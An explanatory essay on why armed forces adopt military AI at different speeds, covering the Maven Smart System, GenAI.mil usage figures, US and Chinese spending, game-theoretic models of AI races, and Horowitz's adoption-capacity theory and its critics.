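# Uneven Military Adoption of AI: Procurement Delay, Outdated Doctrine and the Risk of Escalation

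## What does it mean for one armed force to adopt AI faster than another?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that normally requires human intelligence, such as spotting a tank in drone footage, steering a drone that has lost its radio link, or drafting a report. Many states are adopting it, at different speeds. The speeds differ partly because of buying, which can take years, and partly because of doctrine (a force's official teaching on how to fight), training and organisation, which tend to change more slowly than equipment. Analysts disagree about whether the resulting gaps make war more likely.

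A force has access to AI when it can obtain a working system. It has adopted AI when ordinary units use the system routinely and the force has organised, trained and supplied them to do so. Adoption does not guarantee a military advantage, because an opponent will try to make the system useless. An adoption gap is the difference between two armed forces in how widely and how well they use a given kind of system.

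### From laboratory to routine use

In theory, a new system goes through research, purchase, testing, fielding (delivery of a working system to units), training, doctrine and finally routine use. The Maven Smart System, which the US military increasingly uses for intelligence and targeting, has gone through most of these stages, but in a different order.

It grew out of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in 2017 to find objects in imagery and video, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. In *AI on the Frontline* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps notes that Maven went from training algorithms to live operational use in under a year, and treats it as the model of a programme driven by senior leaders.

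Much of the testing took place inside a working headquarters. In 2020 General Michael Kurilla told the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps". MeriTalk reported that the corps began an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers used software to search wide-area surveillance data for possible targets, then passed them digitally to a unit that could fire. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits the development of the Maven Smart System to these repeated exercises, in which soldiers and technology companies worked side by side. The system spread partly because Kurilla later took over Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. C4ISRNET reported that he brought the approach and parts of Maven with him.

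Maven was already in wide use when the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon in March 2026 to make it a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, and who linked the rise to the war with Iran. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened Maven accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the updated implementation plan was to follow separately, so Marines could use Maven before they had the new plan.

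Kreps describes four other routes to adoption: programmes ordered from above, trials inside exercises, unapproved "shadow" use of commercial tools, and constant updates during a war, as with Ukraine's battlefield-data system Delta. All four shorten the procurement lag, the time between a technology becoming available and reaching units. But they do not automatically shorten the doctrinal lag, the time between fielding a system and having procedures for it that have been tested and taught. According to Kreps, India deployed its AI air-defence network Akashteer in 2024 before it had fully written down the procedures.

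### The checklist: what has to change besides the equipment

US planners use a checklist for this problem called DOTMLPF-P. The table uses plain-language definitions from the Defense Acquisition University, the Pentagon's school for its buyers, as reproduced in Soldier Systems' *DOTMLPF*. It fills the gaps from U.S. Space Force's *Space Force Instruction 10-202* (2026), which makes the checklist compulsory for that service. The right-hand column is illustrative.

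| Item | What it covers | What target-recognition software might need |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | How the force fights | A rule for when staff may act on a detection |
| Organisation | How the force groups itself to fight | A team with authority to pass detections on |
| Training | How people prepare | Practice with false and missed detections |
| Materiel | Weapons, spares and other equipment | Screens, servers, data links |
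| Leadership and education | How leaders learn to lead, from squad to general | Commanders who know what a confidence score means |
| Personnel | Enough qualified people | Analysts and data engineers in post |
| Facilities | Buildings, sites and utilities | Secure rooms and computing power |
| Policy | Law, authority and agreements with allies | Legal review, rules for sharing data |

When the Space Force acquires new equipment, it analyses everything else that has to change as a result. For a large conventional purchase, planners must request money for simulators and other training systems at least 48 months before the integrated test of the finished system. They must request the people 36 months before the test, propose any new unit 15 months before, and have a pilot course ready 12 months before. For software, staff are supposed to revise procedures and lessons with every release. For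 urgent purchases, draft procedures must be ready on the day of delivery. According to the service's instruction, a force that fails to fit its organisation to a new system may underuse it.

Practice has been patchier than those rules. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed officials, soldiers and manufacturers for *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). One of his cases is Replicator, a 2023 Pentagon initiative to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems. It came with no new doctrine or organisation, so units received drones without guidance on how to use them. A defence official also told Steckler about a warship captain who put off installing an AI-based software update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement because the captain was unsure about using it in combat. This is a single anecdote from an unnamed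 official, but the choice was reasonable for someone with a ship to protect and no tested procedure to follow.

Staffing can also lag. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### Three kinds of military AI

Saying that a country is ahead in military AI means little without specifying which kind of AI. Three kinds matter here, and they spread at very different speeds.

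**Decision-support systems**, such as Maven, sort information for the people who decide or recommend actions to them, such as striking a target. They run largely on computers and networks, so a force can add users without building a factory, and Steckler considers software-only tools simpler to build and scale than drones. Hardware still limits them, because the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. Officials told Harper's conference audience that secure computing power was among their biggest challenges.

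**Autonomy in drones and weapons** spreads more slowly. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Few of the drones now in combat can do this. Steckler found that unmanned systems in Ukraine still needed at least one human pilot, although many use AI to navigate or to keep tracking a target the pilot has chosen. The software has to run on a small, battery-powered machine, and the best object-detection models for such hardware perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Armed forces also need motors, batteries, spare parts and trained people. US Army operators of the larger drones train for at least a year before they fly real missions.

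**Office software** spreads fastest. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its employees commercial chatbots for drafting, summarising and research. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that, according to chief technology officer Emil Michael, the department had 80,000 AI users at that point and 1.5 million six months later. Michael added that these were average employees and not "the warfighters in Central Command". Many of them already used chatbots at home, and a mistake in a job description doesn't endanger lives. An armed force could lead the world in adopting this kind of AI without gaining any new combat capability.

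### Two forces, one piece of software

Suppose two forces buy the same target-recognition software on the same day. In each force, the software flags 120 possible vehicles an hour, of which 90 are real and 30 are false alarms. Each force has three analysts, who together have 180 minutes of checking time per hour. The numbers are invented, but the example builds on one by Kreps, in which two allied teams receive the same surveillance feed but handle the AI's output differently.

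Force A has rewritten its procedures and trained its staff. An analyst spends one minute confirming each of the 60 detections with a high confidence score and three minutes checking each of the 40 with a medium score. The remaining 20 go back to the drone crew for a second look. The checks take 60 × 1 + 40 × 3 = 180 minutes of analyst time, so the analysts handle 100 detections an hour and keep up.

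Force B has installed the software and changed nothing else. Its analysts handle every detection as they handled reports from human observers. They replay the footage, fill in a form and telephone a staff officer, which takes six minutes. Each hour they get through 30 detections, and 90 more join the queue. By the third hour, many of the vehicles they are checking have probably driven away.

Force B's commander may then tell the analysts to stop checking and forward everything. All 120 detections go through, including the 30 that are wrong, which might be tractors, decoys or the force's own vehicles. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and here it comes as much from haste as from trust in the machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) distinguishes "hype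 periods", when people believe a technology works better than it does, from "trust gaps", when it works better than they believe.

The two forces have equal access, with identical contracts, delivery dates and licence counts, yet Force A can act on more than three times as many checked detections. This may or may not give it an advantage, since the enemy may use large numbers of plywood decoy tanks, or Force A may have only ten shells.

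### Why adoption is hard to measure

Someone comparing the two forces from public records would find no gap, because budgets, announcements and contracts record what governments intend or permit, which can be far from what units can actually do. The Pentagon's contract for Maven has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, but that figure limits spending and does not show how many staffs use the system well. Replicator's announced goal was several thousand systems within 18 to 24 months, but Steckler writes that it had delivered hundreds by the deadline in August 2025. Lists of projects are not much more informative. Officials told GAO that the department had 378 AI "use cases" as of February 2026, but a single use case can be a tool with a dozen users or a hundred thousand.

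Even deliveries can be a misleading measure of adoption, because units may not use what they receive. For about a decade the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. Steckler, who served in a squadron that used this pairing, reports that units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat. Meanwhile, the Army named that squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, after announcing the end of the programme, the Army was still publishing papers that praised the idea.

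User counts can overstate how much a force uses AI, as GenAI.mil shows. Michael said in June 2026 that a million and a half people were using AI "every day". Three weeks earlier, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) had reported official figures of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since the launch. That is about 44 prompts per user in roughly five months. At one prompt a day each, 1.3 million people would have reached 57 million in six weeks. Late arrivals do not explain the shortfall, since the platform had passed a million "unique users" within about two months of its launch, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Many people had evidently tried the tool and seldom used it again. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the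 newest figure, which is a better measure because it covers a fixed period, though it would still count someone who asked one question that week. Only 50,000 people had signed up for training by June, and there was a waiting list.

Better measures would look at what units do. One is whether they have given up their old tools. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A staff that has switched off its old system depends on the new one, while someone who only has an account may not. Another measure is the share of units that have completed an exercise with the system while an opposing team jammed and deceived it, along with their speed and error rate compared with the old method. Kreps proposes giving several units identical inputs and comparing what they do, which would quickly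 show the difference between Force A and Force B. Kreps also wants every AI-assisted recommendation to carry a record of the time, the model version and the evidence behind it. Commanders could then count how often their staff accepted, corrected or ignored the software. GAO notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for metrics of effect on the mission.

### Escalation and stability

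Armed forces have good reasons to keep such measurements secret, so a government often has to judge a rival's progress from budgets and announcements. It may mistake a Force B for a Force A, or the reverse. A **miscalculation** is a decision based on a wrong estimate of the other side's strength, intentions or likely response.

**Escalation** is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as from shooting down drones to bombing the airfields they fly from. It is inadvertent when one side crosses the other's threshold without intending to. For example, one side may regard a strike on a radar station as minor while the other sees it as the first move against its nuclear forces.

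A state that starts a **preventive war** expects the balance of power to shift against it over the coming years and prefers to fight now. A state that launches a **pre-emptive strike** believes the other side is about to attack, perhaps within hours, and wants to strike first. A rival's rapid adoption of AI could influence a decision to start a preventive war, and a false alarm from a warning system could influence a decision to launch a pre-emptive strike.

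**Strategic stability** is the condition in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Cold War strategists developed the idea for nuclear weapons, and Horowitz applies it more broadly to countries that see the balance of capabilities and intentions between them as stable. Such countries may still go to war, but only if at least one of them deliberately chooses to.

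## Is the competition to adopt military AI an arms race?

Officials often call the competition to adopt military AI an arms race. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, warned against falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Political scientists define the term more narrowly, and by their definition the answer depends largely on spending.

Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that the competition to adopt military AI is not an arms race. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an **arms race**, which involves states with roughly comparable capabilities whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not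 domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25.

Other scholars set different thresholds, and some set none, but a rapid build-up is a common requirement. Britain and Germany met this requirement when they competed to build warships before the First World War, as did the United States and the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. A state that buys new technology to keep up with a rival is only modernising unless its spending rises rapidly.

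The United States and China are plainly rivals and arguably comparable in strength. It is harder to say whether their spending is abnormal and whether each is reacting to the other.

### AI's share of the defence budget

Scharre argues mainly that military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and most investment in it is private and unrelated to weapons. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition" between the United States and China. On this view, the winner will be the force whose organisation can absorb the technology, which may not be the force that gets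 it first. CSET (2021) likewise warned against treating the competition as a race that the earliest and heaviest user wins, partly because this ignores the new vulnerabilities and costs that AI brings.

The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, would greatly change Scharre's figure. The law firm Greenberg Traurig counts $58.5 billion in the request for AI and joint command and control (the networks that link the services' sensors, commanders and weapons). Of this, $46 billion is for computing infrastructure. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, places that $46 billion in a separate $350 billion package.

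| Budget | AI money | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2020, research and development only | $5 billion | over $700 billion | 0.7% |
| Fiscal year 2027, full request | $58.5 billion | $1,450 billion | 4.0% |
| Fiscal year 2027, without the $350 billion package | $12.5 billion | $1,100 billion | 1.1% |

Congress will probably not pass the $350 billion defence package. It would need a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can approve by simple majority. After the midterm elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, called such a bill "likely off the table". President Trump asked for the money again on 12 November, but Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, described the full request as a long shot. The Senate's regular defence bill includes only about $69 billion of the $350 billion, according to the Senate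 Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If none of that $69 billion goes to AI computing, AI's share will stay close to Scharre's 2025 figure.

Drone spending makes it harder to measure how much the military spends on AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. DefenseScoop reported that the budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion in one year. Although these figures resemble those of an arms race, $14.4 billion of the drone-dominance money is for defending against drones, another $13.5 billion is for logistics, and human pilots still fly most drones. Even if all of this money counted as AI spending, AI and drones together would make up about 9 percent of the full request.

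Wallace's test, however, concerns growth in total military spending, not the share that goes to one technology. Scharre infers that so small a share cannot be driving the total, which is convincing at 1 percent but less so at 9. The full request would raise the total by about 42 percent, far above Wallace's threshold. Without the package, the department's figures imply an increase of roughly 8 percent before inflation. China's government announced increases of 7.2 percent a year for 2023, 2024 and 2025, though outside analysts consider its official budget incomplete. On these numbers, neither country is in an arms race unless Congress unexpectedly approves the package. Even then, rivalry would explain only part of the growth, since the package includes $29.9 billion to repair barracks and other run-down facilities.

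Adoption can speed up even on a flat budget. In *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, Freedberg (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June 2026 that without the reconciliation package the department would have to consider giving up some traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones. A government can also order faster adoption without funding it. In *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) notes that two presidential directives in June told government agencies to adopt AI faster, while an $87.6 billion emergency request that month contained no dedicated money for the software. The article acknowledges that Lackey's company sells such software.

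This kind of contest is better called an **adoption race**, in which each side speeds up adoption because it fears the other will adopt first. It can happen even if total spending stays the same, as long as each side is reacting to the other.

### Do the two sides react to each other?

Official texts suggest that the US government sees itself as in a race. It titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the plan's claim that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The plan is about leadership in AI generally, so it is weak evidence about armed forces. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy is more relevant. It sets up "Pace Setting Projects", which the Department of War describes as a demonstration of the speed it needs "to stay ahead of our adversaries". The Senate Appropriations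 Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify higher spending, and criticizes the US military for being slow to buy new technology and to change its training and doctrine.

Chinese texts contain similar reasoning. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) notes that in 2017 China set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. China's 2019 defence white paper announced that "intelligent warfare" (often translated as "intelligentized" warfare), in which AI plays a central part, was on the horizon. It also warned of "technology surprise" and a growing "technological generation gap", and said that China's forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. Some Chinese scholars imagine a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions, but their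 articles are not policy.

Each government is clearly watching the other, but it is much less clear that either would slow down if the other did. A department that wants money has good reason to mention a rival. A state may also copy what works in someone else's war, whatever its main rival is doing. In its budget overview, the Pentagon also attributes its drone plans to lessons from recent conflicts, and one official told DefenseScoop that the United States needed to work out how to use the kind of drone-on-drone warfare seen in Ukraine.

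Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars intensify competition between great powers by showing which AI systems work and helping to spread them. They consider arms-race dynamics "already observable". They estimate the direction of such effects but not their size.

### The security dilemma as a two-state game

Scharre thinks the competition in military AI is better described as a security dilemma than as an arms race. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the two can end up in a race that neither wants. During the First World War, for example, Germany developed poison gas partly because it feared French work on it. Both sides suffered from the gas, and neither gained much. In 2016 the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, described a version of this dilemma for AI. He asked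 how the United States should respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" and the machines turned out to make decisions faster, even if they were bad ones.

A simple game illustrates the logic. States A and B each choose either to test their AI systems fully and adopt them slowly, or to skip tests and rush adoption. The numbers are the states' payoffs, with A's first.

| | B tests | B rushes |
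|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing. A should therefore rush whatever B does, and the same goes for B. They end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

But untested systems sometimes fail. Suppose a state that rushes alone gets 4 if its systems work and 0 if they break down in combat. If they break down three times in eight, it gets 5/8 × 4 = 2.5 on average. If B tests, A now does better by testing too, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5, so mutual restraint becomes stable. If mutual rushing still gives each side 2, it is also stable, because a state that tests alone gets only 1.

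The outcome then depends on how much the two states trust each other. If A believes that B will test with probability p, testing gives A an average payoff of 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and rushing gives it 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p. Testing is therefore better for A only if p is above 2/3.

A shared danger may not be enough to restrain both sides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar game for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. To reflect the risk of catastrophe, they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. A state that races alone still gets 4, and a state that holds back alone still gets 0. Racing remains each state's best choice, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Their case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that a state's decision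 to race makes its rival more likely to race.

Armed forces may also see failure as less harmful than it is in the game. Scharre points out that accidents caused nearly 32 percent of US service members' deaths between 2006 and 2020, and that commanders treat some accidents as a normal part of military life. Testers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said the testing was rushed because of a funding deadline, so armed forces can cut back on safety testing even without pressure from a foreign rival.

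### What the game leaves out

The game has a single round, but armed forces buy and update systems for decades. Repetition makes restraint easier, even if rushing alone is worth the full 4. Suppose each state tests for as long as the other does, and rushes forever once the other has rushed. A state that rushes first gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to d/(1 − d). They outweigh the gain when d is above 1/2, meaning that the state values the next round more than half as much as this one.

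This only works if each state can see what the other is doing. As Scharre told Rodriguez, countries can count each other's ships and tanks, but they can hardly tell whose swarming algorithm is better. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear arms control. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned one Soviet missile and allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Inspectors have no comparable way to check an AI system for harmful behaviour before it happens. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

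The game treats each state as one decision-maker choosing between fast and slow, but a real programme can be both at once. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet Scharre notes that it took 25 years to go from first concept to operational deployment. Some forces could not rush even if they wanted to, because their purchasing rules or training schools hold them back. A rival may mistake their slow adoption for deliberate restraint.

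The game also does not distinguish between kinds of AI, although even the rapid spread of office chatbots threatens nobody. Competing can sometimes be the right choice. The political scientist Charles Glaser, whom Scharre cites, argues that it can be rational for a state to build up its forces even if its rivals will respond. For example, a stronger force may deter an attack.

### How much should rivals know about each other?

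In the game, states either test fully or rush. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, instead models teams that choose how much safety to give up as they race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e, for "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing.

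Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by g. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − g. Winning that way is worth about s − g to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower will overtake if s − g is greater than (1 − e)s, which means that s is greater than g/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore g/e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Halving the lead raises that chance to 80 percent, and disaster is most likely when the lead is small and enmity is high.

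In this model, knowing more about the rival makes disaster more likely on average. Suppose two teams have the maximum enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which is one third on average, so the chance of disaster rises to about 67 percent. An informed follower knows exactly how much safety it has to cut to win the race, while an uninformed team can only guess whether a cut will be enough.

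Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, and a later model of technology races by Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues, to support the claim that racing makes competitors sacrifice safety. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that greater safety means slower development, so their model is not evidence for that tradeoff. The skipped V-22 tests are better evidence for it.

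The model fits armed forces only loosely. Military adoption has no finish line, and a force that adopts a system second can still use it. When an untested system fails, the force that rushed it into service often suffers most, so it has more reason to test than the teams in the model do. Still, a government that advertises how good its AI is could show a close rival how much testing to skip. Scharre recommends that states be more open about how they test their systems. In the two-state game, that openness could make a rival more than two-thirds sure that the other side is testing, without revealing who is ahead.

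## Why do some armed forces adopt new technology sooner than others?

Real armed forces have less freedom than a government in a two-state game, which simply decides whether to rush. The Royal Navy had the world's largest fleet when it invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, yet the American and Japanese navies later made much better use of carriers. Michael Horowitz explains such cases with adoption-capacity theory, which holds that a new way of fighting requires reorganisation as well as money, and that rich, successful forces are often bad at reorganising.

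### Money and organisation

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) studies major military innovations, meaning changes in how leading armed forces fight that let them get more power out of what they have. Adopting an innovation requires the practice as well as the hardware, so a navy that owns a carrier but cannot run flight operations has not adopted carrier warfare. An innovation starts to spread at its "demonstration point", when someone's use of it shows what it can do, as happened with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Other states can then adopt the innovation, look for a way to counter it, ally with or against the state that has it, or stay neutral.

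How soon an armed force adopts a new technology depends largely on the financial intensity and organisational capital the technology requires. Financial intensity is mainly the cost of each unit, such as one aircraft carrier or one bomb, and it is lower for technology that also has civilian uses. Organisational capital is a force's capacity to change its doctrine, education and training, and some innovations need far more of it than others.

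Suppose an innovation requires a certain amount of money and a certain amount of organisational capital. A force can adopt it successfully only if it has enough of both, so extra money cannot make up for a shortage of organisational capital. A force that spends more may just end up with equipment that its units leave behind, as US Apache squadrons did with their Shadow drones.

Money is fairly easy to measure. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* (2018) describes three indicators that Horowitz uses for organisational capital. The first is how broadly a force defines its job in its internal documents. The US Marines, for example, define theirs more broadly than the Army does. The second is how much of a force's budget goes to experiments. The third is the force's age, counted from the country's last change of regime or last defeat in a major war, on the theory that organisations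 grow rigid as they get older. Horowitz estimates how much organisational capital an innovation requires by looking at how much the first force to master it had.

The two requirements give four combinations:

| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Spreads fast and widely. The first adopter's lead is short, and rich states lose part of their edge. (Horowitz has no case of this kind.) | Flexible newcomers adopt it and established forces stumble. The lead lasts longer. (Suicide bombing) |
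| **Expensive** | Rich states adopt it and pull away from the rest, but not for long from each other. (Nuclear weapons) | Very few adopt it. Most states counter it or find an ally that has it, and the lead lasts longest. (Carrier warfare) |

Horowitz puts the all-big-gun battleship, which Britain introduced with HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, in the middle on both counts. It opened a large gap between new ships and old ones. According to a review of his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, this helped newer naval powers such as Germany, which had no big outdated fleet to remake or abandon.

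### How carrier warfare spread

Aircraft carriers are expensive and among the hardest things for a navy to organise, because the crew has to launch and recover aircraft from a moving ship while working with the rest of the fleet. Admirals who had spent their careers on battleships also had to accept that aircraft might matter more than guns. The Royal Navy at first valued carriers almost entirely for aircraft that could spot for its battleships. The Americans and Japanese, with less invested in battleships, came to use the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own.

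*Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (Van Tol, 1997) traces how the US Navy learned to use aircraft carriers. In the early 1920s, officers at the Naval War College fought carrier battles as tabletop games. The games suggested that carriers' attacks come in pulses, that the number of aircraft in the air matters most, and that the first target should be the enemy's carrier. In 1925 the navy gave the college's head of tactics, Captain Joseph Reeves, command of its experimental carrier, USS *Langley*. Reeves worked out how to launch and land more aircraft, and the college used the results of exercises at sea to revise the rules of its games.

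Britain had no equivalent. The new Royal Air Force had taken over the navy's aircraft and many of its keenest flyers, and it promoted officers who believed in strategic bombing. It also opposed enlarging the carriers' air groups, because every naval aircraft meant one fewer for its own squadrons. The navy could not afford to replace four carriers that it had built before anyone knew what a carrier needed.

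The Americans were also lucky. Van Tol writes that without the naval treaties of the 1920s, they would have finished the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* as battle cruisers instead of carriers. Even with these carriers, the idea of the carrier force as an independent striking arm did not mature until 1944.

After the war, carrier warfare spread much as the theory predicts. The Soviet Union tried for decades to match American carriers and failed, although it had the money and the naval experts, according to Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of Horowitz's book. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) notes that China had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. Most other countries bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. A state that falls behind in military AI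 could similarly buy jammers and decoys, which may cost less than catching up.

The case fits the theory's general idea better than it fits the measurements. By 1918 Britain and the United States had each gone more than a century without a change of regime or defeat in a major war, so age cannot explain why their navies differed. An article in the Yale Review of International Studies argues that Horowitz defines adoption so strictly that even France's nuclear-powered carrier does not qualify. It also argues that "organisational capital" is vague enough to make the theory circular, because a force's capacity is used to explain its success and its success is the evidence for that capacity.

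### Unable or unwilling?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli make the most detailed criticism, which concerns suicide bombing, the case for which Horowitz has the most data. The tactic costs little but forces a group to change how it recruits and trains. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz argues that this is why older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it. Al-Qaeda had few established practices to change, and it sent operatives to learn the tactic from Hezbollah. Across 233 groups, Horowitz found that younger ones were more likely to adopt it.

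In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Gilli and Gilli reanalysed the data and concluded that it does not support the theory. Horowitz replied, and they answered him in *Authors' Response* (2015). They make three main objections.

The Gillis first dispute Horowitz's use of age to measure rigidity. Some of the business research behind his theory attributes rigidity to size, and when the Gillis measured rigidity by size, large groups were no less likely to adopt than small ones. Horowitz replied that his theory draws on a wider literature and gives no reason to expect size to matter.

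Their second objection is more damaging. Horowitz had counted each group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had dissolved long before. A group that existed only in 1983 counted as 23 years old. The variable therefore measures the era in which a group was founded, and 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These newer groups may have been more flexible than older ones, or they may have formed among people who already wanted to use the tactic. Horowitz replied that the founding date is what matters, because groups founded before the tactic first appeared in the early 1980s had to unlearn more. He also ran new tests with a different measure of age. The Gillis point out that those tests cannot separate the two explanations.

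Finally, Horowitz assumed that every group had an interest in the tactic, so he treated groups that did not adopt it as unable to do so. The Gillis argue that suicide bombing appeals most to groups whose enemies are hard to hit in other ways. They measured this by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Once they included it, Horowitz's variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that tanks do not protect police stations or buses, and that the vehicle data stop in 2001. The measure is crude, but the Gillis also found that about 77 percent of suicide attacks hit military, police or political targets, which are usually well guarded.

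The Gillis have the stronger statistical argument, but they do not reject the whole theory. They accept that organisation affects the spread of military innovations in general, and they say their own work shows that it has slowed the spread of drone warfare. Without the suicide-bombing data, the remaining evidence for the theory is a few naval and nuclear histories. The same problem will arise with AI. A force may lack AI targeting software because it cannot absorb it or because it sees no use for it, and an outsider can easily confuse the two.

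### Threats, careers and culture

Adoption-capacity theory explains little about why a force would want to change. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) starts with this question and argues that armed forces left to themselves tend to stick with what they know. Civilian leaders usually allow this until a growing threat frightens them into intervening, often with help from maverick officers. In the late 1930s, for example, the British air force preferred bombers, but ministers pushed it to build more of the fighters it later needed in the Battle of Britain.

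If Posen is right, AI will spread fastest in the armed forces of states whose leaders fear an attack, whether or not those states are rich. Leaders can order equipment, but it is less clear that they can make a force use it well. The Pentagon's civilian leadership launched Replicator, for example, and units still received drones without doctrine for using them.

Stephen Rosen finds the explanation inside the service. According to a reader's notes on his *Winning the Next War* (1991), peacetime change needs a new theory of how to win and respected senior officers who open a path to promotion for those who practise it. The US Navy fits this well. A 1925 law reserved the command of carriers for aviators, and Admiral William Moffett, who ran the navy's aviation bureau from 1921 until his death in 1933, protected officers such as Reeves. In the Royal Navy, by contrast, other careers offered a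 better route to senior rank than flying.

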